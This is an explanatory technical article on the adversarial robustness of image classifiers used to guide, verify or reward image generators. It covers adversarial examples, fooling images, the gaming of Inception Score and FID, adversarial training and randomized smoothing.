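# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers used to verify or guide generated images

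## How classifiers are used to judge and steer generated images

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes such as "hen", "seat belt" or "baseball". Engineers first built classifiers to label photographs. They now also use classifiers and similar scoring models to steer a partly generated image towards a requested class, pick the best of several finished images, or supply the score that an image generator trains on. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier's output stays correct when an optimisation procedure has made or altered an image to change that output. Researchers have studied it since 2013, mostly with a malicious attacker in mind, but image generation raises the same problem even without an attacker.

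### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels enters the classifier as 196,608 numbers, three per pixel. The network transforms these numbers layer by layer and ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $z_y$ is the logit for class $y$. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ of the correct class, averaged over labelled images. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

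Softmax divides 100% among the listed classes whatever the image shows, so a high probability does not show that the image resembles anything in the training set. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that when almost any input is multiplied by a large enough factor, the probability of some class approaches 1. They note that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but that the same technique can in principle produce confident predictions for images too.

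Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which is a set of labelled images kept out of training. This figure is an average over images of one kind, and it can fall even on new images collected in much the same way. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original recipe as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tried, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. Because the ranking of the models hardly changed, they attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than over-tuning to the old test set. Test accuracy is therefore a decent guide to which of two classifiers is better on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't guarantee similar performance on images that a search procedure has selected for their scores.

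The other quantity that matters here is the gradient of a score with respect to the image, $\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x)$. It has one entry for every number in the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the log-probability of class $y$ changes as that number changes. If $y$ is "hen", slightly raising the pixel values where the entry is positive and lowering them where it is negative increases the probability of "hen", but does not necessarily make the picture look more like a hen. Cross-entropy training rewards correct outputs but does not constrain the gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) reproduces a 2020 proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's input gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy.

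### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. To train one, a developer takes a real image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at level $t$, from all of it at $t=0$ to none at the last level, $T$. The network is trained to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, with squared error as the loss.

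Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise $x_T$. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the sampler removes a portion of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used 250 steps in their architecture comparisons and found that 25 could suffice. The network can also take a class label or a text prompt as an extra input. Some samplers add no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the final image.

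A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses one network to turn a random vector into an image in a single pass. It trains that network against a second one that classifies images as real or generated.

### Guidance signal, verifier, reward model

A scoring model can be used at different points in this process. These uses differ in what information the optimiser can get from the model and what it may change in response.

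In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol developed, the sampler adds the classifier's input gradient to each denoising step as the guidance signal. The sampler has full access to the classifier's gradients and directly changes the pixels of the half-finished image. An ordinary classifier would fail on images that are mostly noise, so the method needs a time-dependent classifier that is trained on noisy images and given the noise level.

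A verifier is a model whose score is used to accept, reject or rank finished or half-finished images. The simplest procedure, described by Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, is to draw many starting noises, generate an image from each, and keep the image with the highest score. This search uses only the scores and changes only the sampler's input noise, leaving the generator unchanged.

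A reward model scores a generator's images, and the optimiser changes the generator's weights to raise that score. It may use gradients if the training code can pass them back through the reward model and into the generator. It may instead use scores alone, as reinforcement learning does by making high-scoring outputs more likely. The changed weights affect every image the generator makes afterwards, including images for prompts whose images were never scored.

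These differences affect how far an optimiser can stray from the generator's original range of images. Selecting among starting noises can only return images that the unmodified generator could already make. Guidance can push an image outside that range, although each later denoising step tends to pull it back towards something that looks like a photograph. Training changes which images the generator can make.

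### How researchers score generators

To say whether any of this improves the images, researchers need a measure of quality, and the two best-known measures both rest on a classifier named Inception. The Inception Score (IS) runs it on a large set of generated images and compares the probabilities for each image, $p(y\mid x)$, with the average over all of them, $p(y)$. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, set out the formula and its range:

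$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{KL}(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y))\big),\qquad 1\le \mathrm{IS}\le 1000$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The Inception Score is high when the Inception classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images spread evenly over all 1,000 classes. The formula doesn't include real photographs or measure variety within a class, so a generator that produced only one convincing picture per class could come close to the maximum.

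The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does use real images. It takes 2,048 numbers, called features, from the layer of Inception just before the logits, for tens of thousands of real and generated images. It then summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and computes the distance between the two summaries (subscript $r$ for real, $g$ for generated):

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

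A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, but because FID combines realism and variety in one number, very different failures can produce the same value. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) compares versions of a face-generating GAN. One version made good faces with moderate variety and another made varied faces that were nearly all of low quality, yet their FIDs were almost equal.

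Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report two numbers, precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) describes the pair as measuring how close the generated images come to the target and how much of the target they cover. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues define each region by placing a sphere around each image's feature vector, just wide enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. The features come from VGG-16, an image classifier, so precision and recall depend on a classifier just as FID does.

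Barratt and Sharma ran two copies of Inception, with ImageNet accuracies of 77.2% and 77.7%, on the same set of small photographs, and the Inception Scores differed by 11.5%. More seriously, experimenters have achieved excellent values on both measures without good images, by manipulating pixels, selecting images and adjusting weights.

Pixels are the easiest route. Barratt and Sharma started from random noise and followed Inception's gradient for 100 small steps per image, aiming at each of the 1,000 classes in turn. The result still looked like noise and scored 986 out of 1,000. When they began with a GAN's pictures instead, the altered pictures looked no more natural than before and scored about 900, at a time when published generators scored around 10. FID gives way in the same manner. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, optimised 512 small noise images until their Inception mean and covariance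 matched those of real photographs. The noise obtained an FID of 24.7, while a fresh set of real photographs obtained 58.6. (With so few images all FIDs run high, and neither number is comparable with the values usually published.)

Selecting among generated images can lower the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) without changing any pixels. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) generated 250,000 candidates with a GAN and drew 50,000 images from them using weights computed to lower FID. FID fell by between 42% and 72% across five datasets, which would normally count as a breakthrough, but the images showed no clear improvement. On the face dataset, FID fell by 66%, while a version of the same distance computed with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, fell by 4%.

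Training on FID was long impractical because a reliable estimate needs far more images than fit in one training step. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by keeping running statistics over many steps, and lowered FID on ImageNet to 0.72. That is better than the 1.68 scored by real photographs from the ImageNet validation set, but people comparing pairs still preferred real photographs to the strongest generator in the study. For one smaller generator, FID fell by three quarters while the CLIP-based distance fell by about a tenth. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for this pattern, in which the measure used in training improves much faster than measures kept out of it. Human raters did prefer the further-trained generators to the originals, however. The versions of Yang and colleagues' method that also used other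 networks' features did better on a broader set of measures than the version that used Inception alone.

FID also mismeasures image quality when nobody optimises against it. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found that it failed to reflect how realistic people judged diffusion models' images to be. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that on widely scattered datasets it can get worse as individual images get better. A better FID after classifier guidance is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the images have improved. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) raised the suspicion that guided models might score well on classifier-based measures for reasons other than better images.

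### Optimisation without an attacker

A scoring model's output for an image can be written as $s(x)=q(x)+e(x)$, where $q$ is the quality a careful person would assign and $e$ is the model's error. If $e$ is tiny for almost every image but huge for one in a million, someone who scores a hundred ordinary pictures will almost certainly never notice. But a search through millions of candidates for the highest $s$ will probably find that image and select it because of its error. Using gradients makes the search even faster, since the gradient of $s$ includes the gradient of $e$, and an optimiser can't follow one without the other.

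The problem can therefore arise without a malicious attacker. An engineer who optimises images heavily for a classifier's "hen" score, wanting only better pictures of hens, carries out much the same computation as someone trying to fool the classifier. The result is usually called reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or declines. Ma and colleagues call it verifier hacking when it results from search rather than training. Its severity depends on how large the classifier's errors are relative to real differences in quality, and on how hard and how freely the optimiser searches. When the real differences outweigh the errors, raising the score does improve the images, as human raters confirmed in Yang and colleagues' study.

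### Three kinds of failure

Reports of reward hacking in image generation often run together failures that have different causes and call for different repairs.

The first is adversarial perturbation, in which the optimiser finds a pattern of pixel changes that greatly changes the score but means little or nothing to a person. Barratt and Sharma's altered GAN pictures are an example. The scoring model's result for such an image is clearly wrong, and a second model with different training will often give a different one. The natural fix is to make the classifier more robust.

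Bias in what the scoring model rewards is harder to call an error. The image changes visibly and the model responds as it does to ordinary photographs, but it rewards features other than those the user wanted. ImageNet has no class for "person" or "face", and when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of generated portraits most affected FID, the sensitive regions lay mostly outside the face, on things like seat belts and bow ties. ImageNet classifiers also rely more on texture than on shape, so a generator optimised against one could plausibly score well with a dog that has realistic fur but a badly formed body. Resistance to small perturbations would not correct that preference, but different training data or a different scoring model might.

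Generated images can lose diversity even with a flawless classifier. If it scores each image separately, a thousand copies of one excellent picture score as well as a thousand different excellent pictures. Ma and colleagues saw this when they selected images by the class scores of two pre-trained vision models. More search raised the Inception Score, but variety shrank towards collapse. Ordinary classifier guidance reduces diversity less severely. Kawar and colleagues report that on ImageNet it raised precision from 0.70 to 0.78 and lowered recall from 0.65 to 0.59. FID improved from 5.91 to 2.97, so the loss of diversity was not visible from FID alone. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) tries to build variety into the reward by scoring each image by its effect on the FID of the whole current set. An image can then score lower if the set already holds many like it, but the reward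 inherits FID's dependence on a classifier.

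## 2013 to 2015: small perturbations and fooling images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely visible change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They found such a change for every network and every image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Computer-vision researchers had generally assumed that a classifier that recognises a photograph would still recognise it after a change too small to see.

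### Searching for the smallest change

Take an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output $l$ while keeping every pixel value in range:

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they minimised a sum of two terms instead:

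$$c\,|r|+\mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$$

The first term penalises large changes. The second is the ordinary training loss computed for the wrong label $l$, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in that label. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and varied $c$ to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. Unlike in training, the optimiser changes the image and leaves the weights fixed.

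"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) showed that small changes to various ordinary photographs could make AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, label them "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file.

Random changes to an image reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than changes chosen to fool it. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel brought a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Testing a classifier on randomly noisy images would therefore not have revealed this weakness.

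The altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples against one MNIST network and gave them to a smaller one, which misclassified 20.3% of them. When they made examples against the smaller network instead, the larger one misclassified only 6.6%. Random noise of greater average size than the adversarial changes caused the smaller network no errors. They then split the MNIST training images in half, trained networks on each half, and found that many examples still transferred between networks trained on different halves, which quirks of a single network or training set can't explain.

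Security researchers had already used gradients against simpler classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered an image of a "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7". They also found that adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector.

### Many small changes in the same direction

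Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, arguing that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the image, the score becomes

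$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta$$

Suppose the perturbation $\eta$ can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every value that has a positive weight and decreases every value that has a negative one, so $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ pixel values and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of values even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed.

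A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.001 and each value changes by 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, the score changes by

$$\frac{8}{255}\times 0.001\times 150{,}528\approx 4.72$$

For a two-class classifier this score is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.20. Adding 4.72 gives 2.53, which corresponds to about 93%. If the changes have random signs instead, most of their contributions cancel. With every weight of size 0.001, the log-odds then typically move by about 0.012, and 10% becomes 10.1%. Image size matters too: with the same weights and the same $\epsilon$, an attacker with only the 784 values of an MNIST digit could move the log-odds by just 0.025. (The comparison assumes that the average weight doesn't shrink as images get larger.)

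Neural networks aren't linear overall, but many are nearly linear over short distances, partly because engineers design them that way to make training easier. The gradient of the loss can then stand in for the weights:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

$J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation instead of the optimisation run Szegedy and colleagues used, which made adversarial training, later a standard defence, fast enough to be practical.

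Such a crude step rarely failed, which is evidence that networks are not highly irregular functions. With $\epsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, a maxout network (one built from linear pieces) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon=0.1$ gave an error rate of 87%. On ImageNet, changing pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record switched one network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

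The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of the change matters, rather than the exact point it reaches, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and networks that have learned similar weights will share many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with examples made against a maxout network. When a plain linear classifier also got an example wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to certain reference points, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity didn't account for all the shared mistakes.

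The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits made against it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train. They argued that networks are easy to fool because of the same linearity that makes them easy to train.

Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not which patterns the weights have learned to respond to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the training data that really predict the label but that people can't interpret and small perturbations can disrupt. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.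 If Ilyas and colleagues are right, higher accuracy alone won't make classifiers robust, because a classifier can become more accurate by using non-robust features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that adversarial examples still had no widely accepted explanation, and proposed one based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Because of the overlaps, an attacker can activate many features slightly and have the effects add up in one target feature. This is much the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied inside the network. In toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability. In a real ImageNet network they could test only whether robustness affects superposition,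 and found signs that adversarial training reduces it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes this reduction to the network dropping its non-robust features during adversarial training, which leaves fewer features to store.

### Images evolved from scores alone

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for any image that a classifier would confidently assign to a given class, without starting from a photograph. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures, but most of the results meant nothing to a person. They called them fooling images.

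They searched with an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picked one of these images at random, mutated it and ran the classifier on the result. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that image. The best image for one class could therefore descend from an image kept for another.

The algorithm used the classifier's scores but not its gradients, so hiding the network's weights would not have stopped anyone who could submit images and read the scores. A person who ranks generated images with a verifier has the same kind of access, though Nguyen and colleagues' search had no generator to limit the images it could produce.

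The evolutionary algorithm represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, it stored and mutated every pixel value separately, starting from random noise. In the indirect encoding, it evolved a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because a CPPN is built from functions such as sines and Gaussians, its images tend to have symmetry and repetition. Users of the website Picbreeder had already evolved recognisable pictures with CPPNs by choosing the ones they liked, so the encoding didn't force the images to be unrecognisable.

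The targets were AlexNet for ImageNet and LeNet, a small digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, for MNIST.

| Classifier and encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, direct pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST, CPPN patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet, direct pixels | 20,000 | 21.6% |
| ImageNet, CPPN patterns | 5,000 | 88.1% |

Although the median confidence for direct pixels on ImageNet was low, 45 of the 1,000 classes had noise-like images with a confidence of at least 99%. The 88.1% median for CPPN images was higher than AlexNet's median confidence on the ImageNet validation set, which was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for correctly classified photographs. A confidence threshold strict enough to reject most of the CPPN images would therefore have rejected many correctly classified photographs as well.

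Nguyen and colleagues also started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a chosen class's probability until that probability reached 99.99%. The results were again mostly unrecognisable. Some became clearer when the researchers shrank the pixel values slightly or blurred the image at each step, which lowered the classifier's confidence a little.

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolutionary search was "overkill". An MNIST maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the 10,000 random-noise images they tested. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from random noise towards a chosen class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. Both tests are weaker than requiring 99.99% confidence, and both datasets have only ten classes. They acknowledged that ImageNet might need the heavier search. The poor median for direct pixels suggests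 that it did, at least without gradients.

The noise-like images looked like television static, but many of the CPPN images contained recognizable features of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeats, confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that the network responds to parts and textures more than to the structure of whole objects.

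Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked 200 people to guess which of two labels the classifier had given to each of 48 CPPN images. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than that figure suggests. When people chose among all 48 labels, they matched the classifier on about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance, and much of this agreement came from a few images that plainly resembled their class. Dujmović and colleagues also ran their own experiment with four plausible labels per image. Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, and for the noise-like MNIST images it was at chance.

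The fooling images show different kinds of failure. The noise-like ones resemble adversarial perturbations, because people find nothing in them that belongs to the class. The baseball stitching is closer to a scoring bias, because stitching is a real feature of baseballs but the classifier treats it as sufficient on its own.

### A class for fooling images, and three networks at once

Nguyen and colleagues tried two defenses against their own search for fooling images. In the first, they added a "fooling image" class to the training set, filled it with CPPN images from the search, trained a new network and attacked that network.

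On MNIST they repeated this with 15 networks, adding new fooling images each time. The median confidence of the evolved images dropped to 72.5% against the fourth network but was back at 99.15% against the fifteenth. By then about a quarter of the training images were in the fooling class.

On ImageNet, one round of retraining with fooling images as a new class cut the median confidence on fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The new class needed 9,000 images, about seven times as many as a normal class, and retraining without that imbalance had not helped. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

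The retrained network had probably mostly learned to recognise the CPPN style. It put 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class, and a search with a different encoding might well have got round it. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. They trained a maxout network until it no longer made confident mistakes on random noise, but one gradient step from the noise fooled it again.

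*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a specially constructed extra class can rule out arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. This guarantee comes from the mathematical form of the class, whereas Nguyen and colleagues relied on examples.

The second defence was an ensemble in which Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three ImageNet networks: AlexNet, a close variant called CaffeNet, and GoogLeNet, which has a quite different design. Images evolved against one network usually got a different label from another, which gave some reason to expect an ensemble to help. AlexNet gave the same label to only 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet alone, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet alone. But when the search optimised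 the average of all three networks, it reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes within 4,000 generations, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so those images fooled GoogLeNet as well as the other two.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that combining networks gave little protection. Their ensemble of twelve MNIST networks, which differed only in their random seeds, misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples designed to fool the whole ensemble. It still misclassified 87.9% when the examples were designed to fool just one member. A second network is useful for checking images that someone optimised against the first, but much of that benefit disappears if they optimise against both.

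### Too much space for each class

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for fooling images is that the classifiers they tested were discriminative models, which learn the probability of a label given an image, $p(y\mid x)$. Such a model divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the region it gives to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples fill. An image deep inside the "hen" region, a long way from any boundary, can therefore get a very high score even if it is far from any photograph of a hen.

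A generative model of the joint probability $p(x,y)$ contains more information. It also gives $p(x)$, which measures how likely the image is in the first place:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\sum_y p(x,y)$$

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a photograph of a hen has a joint density of 999 with the label "hen" and 1 with all the other labels together, while a meaningless pattern has densities of 0.000999 and 0.000001. The photograph is a million times as likely as the pattern, but the probability of "hen" is 99.9% for both, because dividing by the total density $p(x)$ removes that difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a system that also computed $p(x)$ might be harder to fool, because it could discount the classifier's confidence when $p(x)$ was low.

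Biggio and colleagues had already made much the same observation from the attacker's side. They noted that a classifier's score does not account for $p(x)$ and that training hardly constrains it where there are no data. To keep their attack out of such regions, they added a term that rewarded closeness to real examples of the target class. The altered "3" only weakly resembled a "7" without the term, but looked like a mixture of the two digits when it was included. The term constrained the search rather than the classifier, but it shows that information about real images can change what an optimiser produces.

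Hein and colleagues later proved that scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU network nearly certain of some class, which supports the part of the hypothesis about oversized regions. They also proved that RBF networks instead assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far enough from the training data.

There was less evidence on the generative half, and it was less encouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative model of MNIST digits, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, whose error rate on normal digits was 0.88%. With $\epsilon=0.25$, it misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial examples, so generative training is not enough to make a model's labels reliable. But Goodfellow and colleagues did not check whether the altered digits had a low $p(x)$, the warning sign Nguyen and colleagues had proposed. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test their proposal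 on ImageNet, because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to images of that size and variety. Over the next few years other researchers used generative models to detect unfamiliar inputs, but by 2018 Hein and colleagues could cite two reports that such models sometimes give a high density to kinds of input they were not meant to model. Tests with diffusion models began in 2022.

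## 2014 to 2026: defences for classifiers and how they are tested

Since 2014 researchers have proposed many ways to protect classifiers from adversarial examples, but stronger attacks have defeated most of them. The main exception is adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on images perturbed to raise its loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method made such images quick to compute. But networks trained on them with large perturbation budgets learned to resist little besides that one-step attack.

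### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, an attacker searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss $J$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The $L_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any pixel value, and it can be at most the budget $\epsilon$. In the outer problem, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average of this worst-case loss over the training images. If the worst-case loss were small for every image, no perturbation within the budget could make the network misclassify an image.

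The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every pixel value by a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
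3. Move any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

For CIFAR-10, the attack used in training took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. If a pixel's original value is 100 and the attack starts it at 103, steps that keep raising it take it to 105, 107 and then 108, the maximum the budget allows. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image.

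PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, so it might miss much worse perturbations. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients.

On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, the one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on unaltered photographs, 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD.

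Network size also mattered. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class when trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that the boundary between two classes has to be more complicated to avoid a whole box around each training image instead of a single point.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet and 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

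Adversarial training also needs far more computation and data than ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The paper's best CIFAR-10 network trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images, while the original training set has 50,000. Training for longer on a small dataset can make a network less robust. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a network's accuracy on attacked test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell as training went on.

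Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% with more scale. Even reaching human level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors.

Adversarial training makes a classifier resistant to one kind of perturbation, up to one size. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Robustness also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an $L_2$ budget lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot, which an $L_\infty$ budget forbids. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several norms and reports an average "worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points. The design of the network can narrow such gaps.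 *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes to architecture and training improved robustness to the $L_\infty$ attacks used in training, and improved robustness to other attacks even more.

### Guarantees from random noise

When an attack on an adversarially trained network fails, a better attack might still succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead proved a limit below which no attack can work. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class under this noise, $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer then can't change for any perturbation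 with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose that $\sigma=0.5$ and that 90% of the noisy copies come out as "hen" and 10% as "duck". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$, the certified radius $R$ is about 0.64. With a split of 99% to 1% it would be about 1.16.

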